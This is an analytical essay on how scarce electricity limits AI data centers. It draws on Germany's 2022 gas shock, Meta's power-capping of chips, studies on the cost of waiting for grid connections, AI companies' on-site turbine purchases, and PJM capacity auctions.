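Moll and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the forecast, compared the following nine months with the same months of 2019 to 2021. The missing Russian gas equaled 41 percent of earlier consumption. Extra gas from Norway, the United States and other suppliers equaled 33 percent of earlier consumption, although some of it went into storage. Germany cut its gas use by 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households and small businesses 17 percent less.

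German GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter, and then stagnated. These figures are not a direct test of the forecast, which compared Germany with a Germany that had kept its gas. But for the loss to have been 12 percent, the economy would otherwise have had to grow by about 12 percent. Gas rose from about 1 percent of national spending to about 4 percent. The economists had assumed a quadrupling of this share in one of their calculations, and their shortcut implies a resulting loss of about 1 percent.

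Output in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, glass and paper, fell by close to 20 percent, while the rest of industry declined only slightly. BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas, and imported ammonia from its plants abroad, including in the United States. Some glassmakers switched furnaces from gas to fuel oil.

A furnace that can only burn gas has an elasticity near zero, but a country with thousands of firms, foreign suppliers and customers who can buy something else has a higher one. Elasticities also rise with time, because changes such as converting a furnace can't be made overnight. Germany's factories had a summer to prepare for the months when heating would compete for the gas.

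### What the critics thought Germany had proved

In comments published with the review, economists mostly agreed that the forecast had been right but disagreed about why. James Hamilton, known for his work on oil shocks, thought the main reason was that Germany passed less gas on to its neighbors, rather than anything that happened in German factories. Pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic meters a month, more than 40 percent, but much of that gas used to go on to other countries. Germany's net imports fell by only about 2 billion cubic meters a month, so he argued that it had not cut its own use by as much as people supposed.

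He also objected that the CES calculation holds labor and capital fixed, which rules out a recession by assumption, since a recession is a fall in the use of workers and machines. In past oil shocks, he argued, the harm came mostly from drivers who paid more for fuel and stopped buying cars. Moll and colleagues accepted that leaving out such effects on demand was probably the biggest gap in the original analysis. They rejected the other common explanation, luck. The weather in 2022 was only slightly milder than the long-term trend, and this accounts for less than 13 percent of the gas saved that year. The winter after the cutoff was slightly colder than the average of the previous four, and low output from French nuclear plants and European dams made matters worse.

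Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, praised the forecast but pointed out that such models assume that prices and incentives still work. Germany kept them working with its "gas price brake", which left the price of each extra kilowatt-hour unchanged and paid households a credit based on their past use. For example, a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year before the price rose from 5 to 25 cents received a credit of 13 cents on 80 percent of its old consumption, or €1,040, whether or not it saved gas. It still saved the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut, whereas a price cap of 12 cents would have reduced that saving by more than half.

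Benjamin Harris asked why the gas cut had reduced production so little when the recent semiconductor shortage had disrupted carmakers and electronics firms badly enough to add to inflation. Nobody in the discussion settled the question. One likely answer is that a carmaker can't import a missing control chip inside another product, the way BASF could import gas in the form of ammonia. The German result is strong evidence that people close to a production process underestimate how well an economy adapts, but it doesn't show that every cheap input is easy to replace.

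### More chips on the same power

An AI data center gives a more direct measurement of whether chips can replace power. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta planned a 150-megawatt site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They write that power had overtaken the supply of AI chips as the main limit on AI development. Electricity was still a small cost for them, and they considered the bill less important than using all the available power.

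A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, but its operator can set a lower limit in software, which makes the chip run more slowly. Because the site's power was fixed, a lower limit per chip left room for more chips. Meta's planners looked for the limit that gave the highest total performance, which is the number of chips times the performance of each.

The last few hundred watts add little to a chip's speed. Memory runs as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, and the time chips spend passing data to one another depends little on power. Lowering the power mainly slows the heaviest arithmetic. Meta simulated training large models at several power limits per chip, with the same total power for every site.

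| Power limit per chip | Performance of one chip | Performance of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 watts | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 watts | 95 | 109 |
| 900 watts | 88 | 106 |

The planners chose 960 watts, 80 percent of the maximum. They calculated that the site could then hold about 86,000 chips, compared with 74,000 at full power, and do around 11 percent more work. The network's switches later limited the number installed to about 83,000. The 11 percent comes from rounded figures and looks a little high beside the simulated gains at 1,000 and 900 watts, so "roughly a tenth" is a safer summary.

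After installation, Meta's engineers found that the racks' own power meters read too high. Correcting for this let them raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which added 2 to 3 percent. Because of where the equipment stood, each switchboard fed a different mix of racks. The fullest switchboard set the limit for a training job running across all of them, since the whole job waits for its slowest chips. Ardestani and colleagues estimated that this left 5 to 10 percent of the power unused. A control program called Dimmer recovered part of it, adding about another 2 percent. Dimmer reads the power draw every second and, when a switchboard nears 97 percent of its rating, slightly turns down all the chips on that switchboard. It has time to react because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads.

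Together these steps gave Meta about 14 percent more computing from the same 150 megawatts.

The single-chip figures also allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. With a 7 percent cost share for electricity and a starting point of 1,200 watts, the CES formula matches Meta's numbers at an elasticity of about 0.06. It gives a loss of 4.8 percent at 1,000 watts and 11.9 percent at 900, compared with 5 and 12 percent in the simulation. The estimate rests on two simulated points and counts only the chip's own power. An estimate for the whole rack would be lower, because the rack's other parts keep drawing power and its total therefore falls by a smaller percentage than the chips' power does. At 0.06, a site that lost 30 percent of its power would lose about 17 percent of its computing. The loss would probably be larger in practice, since memory runs 15 percent slower at an 800-watt limit.

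Meta's choice also suggests how much the power was worth to it. To gain the same 11 percent at full power per chip, the company would have needed 16.5 more megawatts and about 82,000 chips. It planned for 86,000 chips at lower power instead. At the broker Bernstein's estimate of about $47,000 per chip, the 4,000 additional chips cost about $45 million a year. The 16.5 megawatts they replaced would have supplied at most 145 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the plan made sense only if a kilowatt-hour was worth at least 31 cents to Meta, nearly four times the average industrial price. This estimate is crude because it depends on a small difference between rounded numbers and on a chip price Meta may not pay. But it illustrates why electricity's share of costs can understate the importance of power at a site that can't buy more.

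Replacing chips with better ones increases computing output far more than slowing them down does. Ardestani and colleagues compared their design with a site of the same size filled with H100s, the previous generation. The H100 site could hold about 108,000 chips at 700 watts each, and their design does 1.9 times as much work with fewer chips. That gain came from Nvidia's engineering, so a developer that already has the latest chips has to wait for the next generation to repeat it.

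### Where the German comparison holds and where it breaks

The German debate supports doubts that power will hold AI back, because it shows that looking at just one plant can be misleading. A single GB200 seems to need its 1,200 watts just as a glass furnace seems to need its gas, but Meta's planners got more computing from a fixed power budget by giving each chip less power. An AI developer can also move work to a site with spare power, much as BASF did with ammonia, or find ways to train a model with less computing. These options make the elasticity for a whole company higher than 0.06, although nobody measured by how much in either case.

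The first problem with the comparison is that an AI industry short of power would be in the position of the chemical company BASF, not of Germany as a whole. In Hassan's summary, the gas shock may have been a major one for BASF but not for the German economy. Similarly, AI companies might lose a large part of their growth to a power shortage that the wider economy hardly noticed. The relevant German figure for AI is therefore the drop of nearly 20 percent in the output of energy-intensive industries, rather than the country's 1 percent loss.

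A low elasticity also implies a larger loss of output for a data center than for Germany, because electricity is about 7 percent of the cost of AI computing, while gas was 1 percent of German spending. At an elasticity of 0.05, a 20 percent cut reduces output by 2.7 percent with the German share and 8.8 percent with the AI share.

Germany could also buy gas from other sellers, such as Norway. It replaced most of the gas it lost through existing pipelines and ports, and it could draw on gas stored the previous summer. A data center has one grid connection, and batteries can't power it through a winter. Its closest equivalent to another seller is turbines on its own land, which can take a year and a half to arrive.

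When gas ran short in Germany, its price rose until some users cut back, and the rise in spending on gas showed how serious the shortage was. A place in an American interconnection queue has no price that rises in this way, so electricity can stay at 7 percent of a developer's costs even while a shortage delays its next site. Hassan's condition that prices still work often isn't met for new data centers.

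The last difference is that Germany had to adapt to a single loss of gas, while AI developers want much more computing every year. Capping the chips' power helps them only up to a point. In Meta's simulation, a site at 900 watts per chip did less work than one at 1,000 watts, even though it held more chips. Every added chip brings processors, network links and cooling that draw power however slowly the chip runs. Past that point, lowering the cap to fit in more chips reduces the site's total computing, whereas in the CES formula an extra chip never reduces output. A developer that has already set the best power cap and wants to double the computing at a site without more power needs chips that do twice as much work per watt.

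## What a year's wait for power costs an AI developer

The break-even prices for a one-gigawatt site assume it already has electricity. A developer still waiting for power loses the computing the site would have done in the meantime, and has to decide how much extra to pay for a source that is available sooner.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of waiting for power across the continental United States. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, took a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needs about 131 megawatts at its peak. They calculated the cost of powering it in several ways at each of 4,317 locations.

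### Waiting times and energy costs

The developer can buy power from the grid at the state's average industrial price, or go off the grid and build either gas turbines with diesel backup or solar panels with batteries. Each source has to power the chips and their cooling for at least 99 percent of the hours in a year. The researchers modeled two solar designs. The cheaper one delivers direct current from the panels to the chips, which run on direct current, and saves an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18 percent, over converting to alternating current and back. The solar results below are for this design unless noted.

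| Source | Assumed wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries | 2 years | Industry experts' estimates of 16 to 24 months |
| Gas turbines | About 4 years | 40 to 42 months to build, stretched by a three-year wait for the turbines |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state | How long power plants completed in 2018–2023 had waited |

The grid figures describe power plants because nobody has systematic data on how long large users of power wait.

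If waiting cost nothing, developers would choose grid power almost everywhere. Grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while off-grid solar in the Permian Basin of West Texas costs 27 cents. Off-grid solar is expensive because the system has to be big enough to get through the longest cloudy spell of the year. The researchers' design for a site half the size in southern California, with a peak need of 65 megawatts, has 447 megawatts of panels. At their figure of about four acres per megawatt, the panels alone would cover nearly 1,900 acres.

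### Adding lost computing to the price of energy

Engineers usually compare power sources by levelized cost, which is everything a source costs over its life divided by all the energy it delivers. Both totals count later years for less, because money that arrives later is worth less. Newkirk and colleagues added the computing a developer forgoes while it waits:

lost computing in a year = idle hours × number of chips × rent per chip-hour

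speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(capitalₜ + running costsₜ + lost computingₜ) ÷ (1 + *r*)^(t+0.5)] ÷ Σ [energyₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)^(t+0.5)]

Here *t* is the year of the project and *r* is 7 percent. The extra half year treats each year's costs as falling in the middle of that year. The panels last 25 years, and the comparison ends in the same year for every option.

They set the rent at $2.40 an hour, Bloomberg's index price for an H100 in May 2025. They treat this as the minimum value of an hour on the chip, reasoning that a company whose own work is worth less than that should rent the chip out instead.

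At a site in southeastern Colorado, the adjustment reverses the ranking of the off-grid options.

| Off-grid source in Colorado | Energy cost per kWh | Lost computing per kWh | Speed-adjusted cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, direct current | 29 cents | 44 cents | 73 cents |
| Solar, alternating current | 37 cents | 44 cents | 82 cents |
| Gas turbines | 17 cents | $1.09 | $1.26 |

Gas is 12 cents cheaper than the better solar design until the lost computing is added, and 53 cents more expensive afterwards.

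Solar with batteries had the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85 percent of locations across the country. The grid had the lowest in the other 15 percent, and gas almost nowhere. When the researchers assumed that a gas plant could be running in three years instead of four, gas had the lowest cost in 35 percent of locations and solar's share fell to 55 percent.

Waiting times also explain some results that sunshine does not. Maine and upstate New York have some of the worst solar conditions in the country. The grid is the better option in Maine, which has the country's shortest wait for a connection, but solar is better in upstate New York, where the wait is longer. In East Texas and Georgia, the grid is the better option because industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes three years.

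These percentages are shares of land area, so an empty stretch of Nevada counts as much as an equally large part of Virginia full of data centers. They also depend heavily on the assumed four-year wait for gas. If gas could be running in two years, as in Epoch AI's examples of smaller turbines, its speed-adjusted cost in Colorado would be 65 cents, which is lower than solar's. Newkirk and colleagues left out piston engines, which *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes as the equipment that off-grid AI sites increasingly order.

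The estimate of a two-year wait for solar could also be optimistic, because it assumes that buying thousands of acres causes no delay. Some of the protective equipment for the direct-current design isn't on the market yet, although the alternating-current design uses ordinary equipment and also beats gas easily in Colorado. The claim that solar is the best choice is therefore much less certain than the claim that a long wait costs more than expensive electricity.

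### One year of computing against 25 years of expensive power

A year's delay for 100,000 chips forgoes

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion.

Solar power at 27 cents costs 21.5 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power at 5.5 cents. The two prices come from opposite ends of Texas, but they are comparable because the study uses a single grid price for each state. If the site drew its full 131 megawatts every hour of the year, the extra cost would be about $0.25 billion a year. Judging by the study's figures, the site draws about 100 megawatts on average, so the extra cost is closer to $0.19 billion.

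The developer gains the $2.1 billion from a year of computing once but pays the $0.19 billion premium for power every year, so the gain covers about eleven years of the premium. The panels last 25 years, and 25 years of the premium, discounted at 7 percent, are worth about $2.2 billion when the site opens. At these prices, opening one year sooner roughly breaks even, and opening two or three years sooner is clearly worth it.

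Grid power is the better choice in East Texas because it takes only a year longer to get than solar. Solar also costs more there than in the Permian Basin because the weather around Houston is less reliable.

The speed-adjusted formula tilts the comparison a little further toward speed. In Colorado, the wait for gas is twice as long as the wait for solar. Since later years are discounted, the lost computing should add less than twice as much to the cost of gas as to the cost of solar. It adds two and a half times as much because a site that opens late also delivers less energy before the common final year, and the formula divides by that smaller amount. Newkirk and colleagues themselves wrote that the difference in total discounted cost should decide the choice.

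By that measure, solar still beats gas in Colorado. A solar-powered site opens two years earlier, which is worth about $3.4 billion in computing at the full rent of $2.40 per chip-hour, but its energy costs roughly $1.3 billion more over the life of the site. If a chip-hour were worth $1, the two sources would be almost equal in value.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer should pay for reliability. Raising the share of hours with power from 90 to 99 percent is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in computing the site would otherwise lose. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth about a tenth of that, and the extra panels and batteries did not pay for themselves at any location in the study. A developer who values computing at $2.40 per chip-hour should accept about 88 hours a year without power.

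### Rent is not profit

For convenience, Newkirk and colleagues count lost computing from the start of the project. One objection is that no developer would buy 100,000 chips and leave them idle for four years while a gas plant is built. The researchers answered that their method does not depend on this, which they called "a strategy no operator would adopt". Any loss before the fastest power source could be running is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the difference in total cost between two options. They added that if the chips arrive after the fastest source is ready, the developer can't make full use of that source's head start.

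A harder objection is that lost rent overstates the cost of a delay, because a developer who opens a year later also buys its chips a year later. It doesn't earn the $2.40 an hour in that year, but it doesn't pay for the chips, the network or the building either. By Dylan Patel's figures, an H100 costs about $1.30 an hour to own and run, excluding electricity. Subtracting this from the rent leaves a loss of $1.10 per chip for each hour of delay, or 70 cents at the $2 he gave as a typical long-term rent.

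| What a chip-hour is worth | One year of the site's computing | Extra price per kWh worth paying for 25 years to open a year sooner | Time that must be saved to justify 27 cents instead of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40, the full rent | $2.1 billion | 21 cents | 1 year |
| $1.10, the same rent less the cost of the chip | $1.0 billion | 9 cents | 2.3 years |
| $0.70, a $2 rent less the cost of the chip | $0.6 billion | 6 cents | 3.6 years |

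The wait is two years for solar and at most five for the grid, so choosing solar can save a developer at most three years. At $1.10, solar at 27 cents would beat grid power at 5.5 cents only where the grid takes more than about four years. At 70 cents, solar would not beat grid power anywhere.

For each location, Newkirk and colleagues calculated the value of a chip-hour at which a developer would be indifferent between solar now and the grid later. This threshold ranges from under $1.00 in the sunniest regions to more than $4.00 in the cloudiest, with a median of $1.61. They considered their result robust because the median is well below the $2.40 rent. But the median is also well above the $1.10 net margin. If only the net margin counts, the grid beats solar in more than half of the locations, and the headline figure of 85 percent does not hold.

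The $2.1 billion is on the high side even as a measure of rent. It works out to nearly $20 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with the $10 to $15 million that Patel gave as the usual price in August 2026.

Whether rent or margin is the right measure depends on the developer. A developer that already owns chips sitting in a warehouse has spent the $1.30 either way, so the delay costs it the full rent less the price of electricity. A developer that hasn't ordered its chips loses only the margin, and might lose even less, because chips bought a year later are usually better. A developer that can rent the same computing in the meantime also loses only the difference between the rent and what its own chips would have cost. But if every developer is short of power, there is no spare computing to rent, and a company may have to turn away work worth far more than $2.40 per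 chip-hour.

Holbrook and colleagues base their argument on that last case. They estimate that selling access to a leading AI model can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, at a gross margin above 90 percent, while a power plant for an off-grid gigawatt site typically costs about $5 billion. Gross profit would then cover the cost of the plant in about 20 days. At the same revenue per megawatt, a year's wait at a site the size of Newkirk and colleagues' example would cost more than $9 billion, over four times the full rent.

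That estimate is for the best-paid use of the newest chips. It is twice Patel's highest figure for Anthropic, and it doesn't apply to computing used for research. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, also sells data on the market for on-site power. But the conclusion would hold for a company like Anthropic even if the true figure were a tenth as high, because the plant would still pay for itself in less than seven months.

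Opening a year sooner is worth much less to a cloud company that rents out chips it has yet to buy. It justifies paying an extra 6 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, which would double or nearly triple the Texas grid price. That fits the Carnegie Endowment's estimate that a year's head start is worth paying at least double the usual price of power.

### What xAI paid to avoid the wait in Memphis

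Elon Musk's AI company xAI opened a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, when it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. That is enough for about 6,000 H100s, by Newkirk and colleagues' ratio of power to chips. Works in Progress reports that the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines instead of waiting for a bigger connection. It planned to switch to the grid once the transmission upgrades were finished and to keep the turbines for emergencies. Holbrook and colleagues confirm that the site took this approach.

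Neither source gives the turbines' price, but Holbrook and colleagues' $5 billion per gigawatt suggests a new 414-megawatt plant would cost at most about $2.1 billion. The additional power could run about 316,000 H100s, which would rent for around $550 million a month at $2.40 an hour. The turbines would then pay for themselves in about four months, or about eight counting only the $1.10 hourly margin. This assumes xAI had enough chips to use all the power. With chips for half of it, both periods would double.

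The Memphis turbines also avoided the main drawback of Newkirk and colleagues' solar plants, whose owner pays the premium for 25 years. Once a grid connection arrives, a site with its own turbines stops buying expensive fuel, and the turbines can serve as backup or be used elsewhere. A developer who plans to use on-site power only until then can therefore pay a much higher price per kilowatt-hour than one who plans to use it permanently.

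xAI's temporary power supply cost more than the turbines alone. The chips' power draw jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out a generator's shaft, so xAI added 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to smooth the swings.

xAI saved time at its next site by putting the power plant in a different state from the data center. The data center is in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and in July 2025 an affiliate bought a former power station site on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let the company run turbines there for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, without an air permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Holbrook and colleagues put the wait for an air permit at a year or more even in the fastest states, so the exemption may have saved as much time as the turbines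 themselves. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

### What Anthropic's generators bought

The terms of Anthropic's $3.4 billion deal come from a single Financial Times report. According to *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the newspaper reported that in late September 2026 Anthropic took over commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier. The deal included the engineering and construction capabilities needed to install them. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company replied to its questions.

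Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but instead took over OnePWR's orders with the manufacturer Caterpillar, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Buys Power For AI Data Centres In $3.4 Billion Deal*. NDTV Profit called the deal the largest known purchase of generating equipment by an AI company.

The time Anthropic gained is less certain than the price. The six-year wait in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* is the average American delivery time for large gas equipment. That wait may not apply to these machines, because the reports don't make clear whether they are turbines or piston engines, and Caterpillar has been expanding its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. A safer estimate is that Anthropic moved up Caterpillar's queue by about two years, since OnePWR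 had placed the orders about two years earlier and then needed more financing.

The generators cost $2,000 per kilowatt. If the site's peak demand is 1.4 times its computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, and it keeps no spare generators, 1.7 gigawatts of generation can support about 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment. That equipment rents for $12 to $16 billion a year at the rates Dylan Patel and Dwarkesh Patel gave, so the generators cost about three months' rent.

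The stricter test counts only the rent left to pay for electricity after other costs. Using Epoch AI's cost figures, that is $2.5 to $6.2 billion a year for a site of this size. To cover their purchase price, the generators must then bring the computing online 7 to 16 months sooner. A two-year gain would cover it even if the generators were worthless afterwards.

So the purchase makes sense even on the measure least favorable to paying for speed, but it doesn't show how much more Anthropic would have paid. The company expects to spend more than $500 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, according to CNA, and $3.4 billion is less than 1 percent of that.

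### The going rate for an earlier delivery

Turbine buyers have begun to sell each other their places in the manufacturers' order books, which puts a direct price on earlier delivery. In the clearest public example that Holbrook and colleagues found, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the turbine's original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included. Such a premium buys delivery within about two years instead of five.

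This premium is small compared with what a site would earn in three years. If all of the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic paid were for equipment, a 46 percent premium would add $920 per kilowatt, or about $1.3 billion for a site with one gigawatt of computing. The same site would earn $6 to $15 billion in three years after paying for everything but electricity. If AI developers were bidding as much as those three years are worth to them, turbine slots would cost several times as much.

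Part of the explanation may be that getting turbines early doesn't guarantee that a site will open early. The site also needs permits, a gas supply, switchgear and workers, and a developer that lacks any of these gains nothing from having its turbines on site. Holbrook and colleagues report that some of the turbines on the resale market now come from failed projects.

Oracle's New Mexico project, which is to supply OpenAI with 1.3 gigawatts of computing, is still waiting for its gas pipeline. The pipeline company has delayed the start from August 2026 to February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May. The developer had designed its turbine plants to stay just under the federal pollution limit that triggers a longer review. After more than 7,000 public comments and the prospect of a hearing, it withdrew its permit applications and switched to fuel cells, which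 emit far less pollution. The state's supreme court then paused the air-permit proceedings for the new design.

In Newkirk and colleagues' model, every wait is certain, so a fast option gets full credit for its speed. A developer should discount the gain by the chance that the plant is late. If on-site power is equally likely to save two years or none, it saves one year of computing on average, which at the full rent barely covers the premium in the Texas example.

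By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 of them placed in the second quarter of that year. It expected about 3 gigawatts of computing to be running on such power by the end of the year.

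## Capped prices in PJM and paused approvals in Texas

Developers can buy turbines early because suppliers have them to sell, but on the public grid, more power may be unavailable or the government may block access to it, however much a developer offers. In the mid-Atlantic states, the price paid to power plants for being available at peak demand rose elevenfold over four auctions, but few new plants appeared. In Texas, the governor ordered officials in August 2026 to stop approving grid connections for data centers, and developers could not pay for an exemption.

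### How PJM's capacity auction sets a price

PJM Interconnection runs the largest grid in the United States, which serves the District of Columbia and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Power plants there earn money from the energy they sell and from a capacity price, which pays them for being available at peak demand whether or not they run. PJM sets this price for each year from June to May in a five-step auction.

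1. PJM forecasts the year's highest demand and adds a reserve. For 2028/29 the reserve target is 20 percent, enough to keep shortages to about one day in ten years.
2. Plant owners offer capacity at a price. PJM counts each plant at less than its full size, depending on how likely it is to run in the riskiest hours. Large users can also make offers, by promising to cut their demand when PJM asks.
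3. PJM draws a curve of what it will pay, which falls as the total amount of capacity approaches the target and passes it.
4. PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until the next one would cost more than the curve allows. Every accepted plant gets the same price, although areas that can't import enough power may end up with a higher one.
5. PJM charges the utilities and other companies that sell electricity to customers, and they pass the cost on.

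For 2028/29, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day. Over 365 days that comes to $16.4 billion.

The auction for 2024/25 cost $2.2 billion. Owners offered about 8,500 megawatts more than PJM needed, so the price was only $28.92. In the next auction, in July 2024, the surplus was down to about 1,000 megawatts, and PJM had to accept almost every offer, including the expensive ones. The price rose to $269.92 and the total cost to $14.7 billion.

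PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) explains why the surplus disappeared. Owners closed about 54 gigawatts of plants between 2011 and 2023, which mattered little while demand was flat and new gas plants were opening. In January 2024, PJM forecast that demand would grow three times as fast as before, mainly because of data centers. A stricter way of counting plants, along with related rule changes, also reduced supply on paper by about 2.6 gigawatts.

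Part of the missing supply was waiting to connect to the grid. Works in Progress reports that the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63 percent less if 30 percent of the renewable projects that had been in PJM's queue for five years or more had been connected.

After that auction, PJM agreed on a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 with the governors of its 13 states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity. The American Public Power Association says the arrangement covers four auctions. All three held so far have ended at the cap. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and the shortfall report.

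| Year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | PJM's simulated price without the cap | Total cost | Reserve bought | Reserve target | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% | None |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% | None |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% | None |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% | 6,517 MW |
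| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% | 6,831 MW |

PJM's auction for 2027/28 was the first to miss its target since the auctions began in 2007. A shortfall leaves PJM running the grid with thinner reserves, which makes blackouts more likely but not certain. In October 2026, for example, warm weather arrived while many plants were closed for maintenance. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, the Department of Energy responded with an emergency order that let PJM call on customers' backup generators as a last resort.

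### What the higher price bought

Removing the price cap would have barely reduced PJM's shortfall in the 2028/29 auction. PJM's simulation of that auction is the best available test of whether the cap causes the shortage. Without the cap, the auction would have cost $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than with it, and PJM would have bought 77 more megawatts, about 1 percent of the shortfall. Owners had offered no other year-round capacity at any price.

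Nearly all of the extra $13.3 billion would have been scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists only because supply can't grow in time. This rent would have gone to plants that had already agreed to be available for $325 or less.

The simulation reuses offers that owners made knowing about the cap, and PJM says it doesn't know what they would have offered without it. In the previous auction, the cap shut out 810 megawatts, about an eighth of that year's shortfall. PJM also thinks the cap reduces supply more gradually, because some owners can earn more by selling capacity to neighboring grids and investors hesitate to build when the price can't rise to cover their costs.

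PJM reported that its auction for 2026/27 brought in nearly 2,700 megawatts of new plants and upgrades to old ones, while its forecast of peak demand rose by more than 5,400 megawatts. The next two auctions brought in 774 and 525 megawatts. PJM bought about 3,700 megawatts more in total in the last auction than in the one before, mostly because it credited plants with more capacity and owners held fewer of them back.

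Few new plants could open quickly because developers got the warning late. PJM estimates that its benchmark new plant takes 44 months to develop, up from 24, so a developer who started one right after the July 2024 auction would finish around March 2028. PJM also fell behind on its auctions, which it normally holds more than three years ahead. It held the one for 2028/29 only 23 months before that year began, so a developer who waited for the result before starting would open a plant almost two years into the period or later. A gigawatt-scale data center, by contrast, can be built in 12 to 18 months.

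The longest delays are in equipment and permits. Large transformers and gas turbines used to take about 18 months to arrive and now take three to four years. Since 2023, PJM has asked developers why they change their construction dates, and permits account for 29 percent of the reasons they give. Many projects never get built. Since 2020, developers have given up signed connection agreements for about 24 gigawatts of plants, more than half of it gas. Projects totaling about 57 more gigawatts have finished PJM's studies, but many have stalled.

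PJM has an interest in this account, because it puts the blame on manufacturers and local officials rather than on PJM's own queue. By PJM's own figures, projects that hoped to open by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021. Works in Progress calls PJM's queue the slowest in the country. PJM has since changed the process and says new applicants will get through in one to two years, but a faster queue would not shorten the wait for a turbine.

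Higher prices have attracted many proposals for new supply. Power Magazine reports that 715 projects totaling 201.5 gigawatts applied in the first round of PJM's new process. That is more than the whole region uses at its peak, though many of the projects will drop out. The small supply response so far is therefore strong evidence of how much higher prices can add in two or three years, but much weaker evidence of how much they can add in six.

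The shortage is uncertain because it rests on forecasts. PJM plans a one-time purchase of new capacity to fill the 2028/29 gap. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, down from the original 6,800, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large users. The lower forecasts could mean that some of the expected data centers were never real and PJM was less short of power than it seemed, or that developers postponed them because they couldn't get power, in which case the shortage caused the lower forecasts.

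### Who pays, and how bills become limits

The capacity price is a small expense for an AI developer. A site with a gigawatt of computing equipment that needs 1.4 gigawatts at its peak would pay about $166 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day, or 2 percent of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a site costs. It would pay about $280 million at the simulated price without the cap.

If a new data center raised the capacity price by $10 per megawatt-day, customers across the region would together pay about $505 million more a year, and the data center would pay about $5 million of that. The data center's willingness to pay the higher price doesn't show that the other customers are willing to pay it.

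Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, estimated that forecast data center demand added $29.4 billion to the cost of the four auctions from 2025/26 to 2028/29, according to Phillips, in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*. That is 46 percent of the auctions' total cost. The estimate depends on a comparison with hypothetical auctions without those data centers, and the firm's head, Joseph Bowring, has argued for a separate auction for data centers. The totals also overstate what customers pay, since many utilities own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

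The effect on households varies. New Jersey's utility board said PJM's capacity prices were the main driver of increases of about $23 to $28 in monthly bills in June 2025, as Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports. Maryland's consumer advocate expected customers of Pepco, a utility near Washington, to pay $2.50 a month more in 2026/27, but customers of the Baltimore utility BGE to pay $3.36 less after credits.

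The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, blames the jump in price on market rules rather than data centers. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* points out that capacity auctions make households pay for forecast demand before anyone builds the data centers. Where plants earn money only for the electricity they deliver, similar growth in demand has not raised prices as much. This fairly describes how the costs reach households in PJM, but changing the market rules would not remove the political problem, since Texas has no capacity auction and its governor stopped new connections anyway.

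When PJM's auction falls short, its utilities still connect new users, including data centers, and everyone shares the higher risk of a blackout. Officials impose limits when they decide that other customers should not bear the cost. The price cap was one such decision. New York halted approvals for new data centers in July 2026 for up to a year while it writes new rules, according to Utility Dive. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

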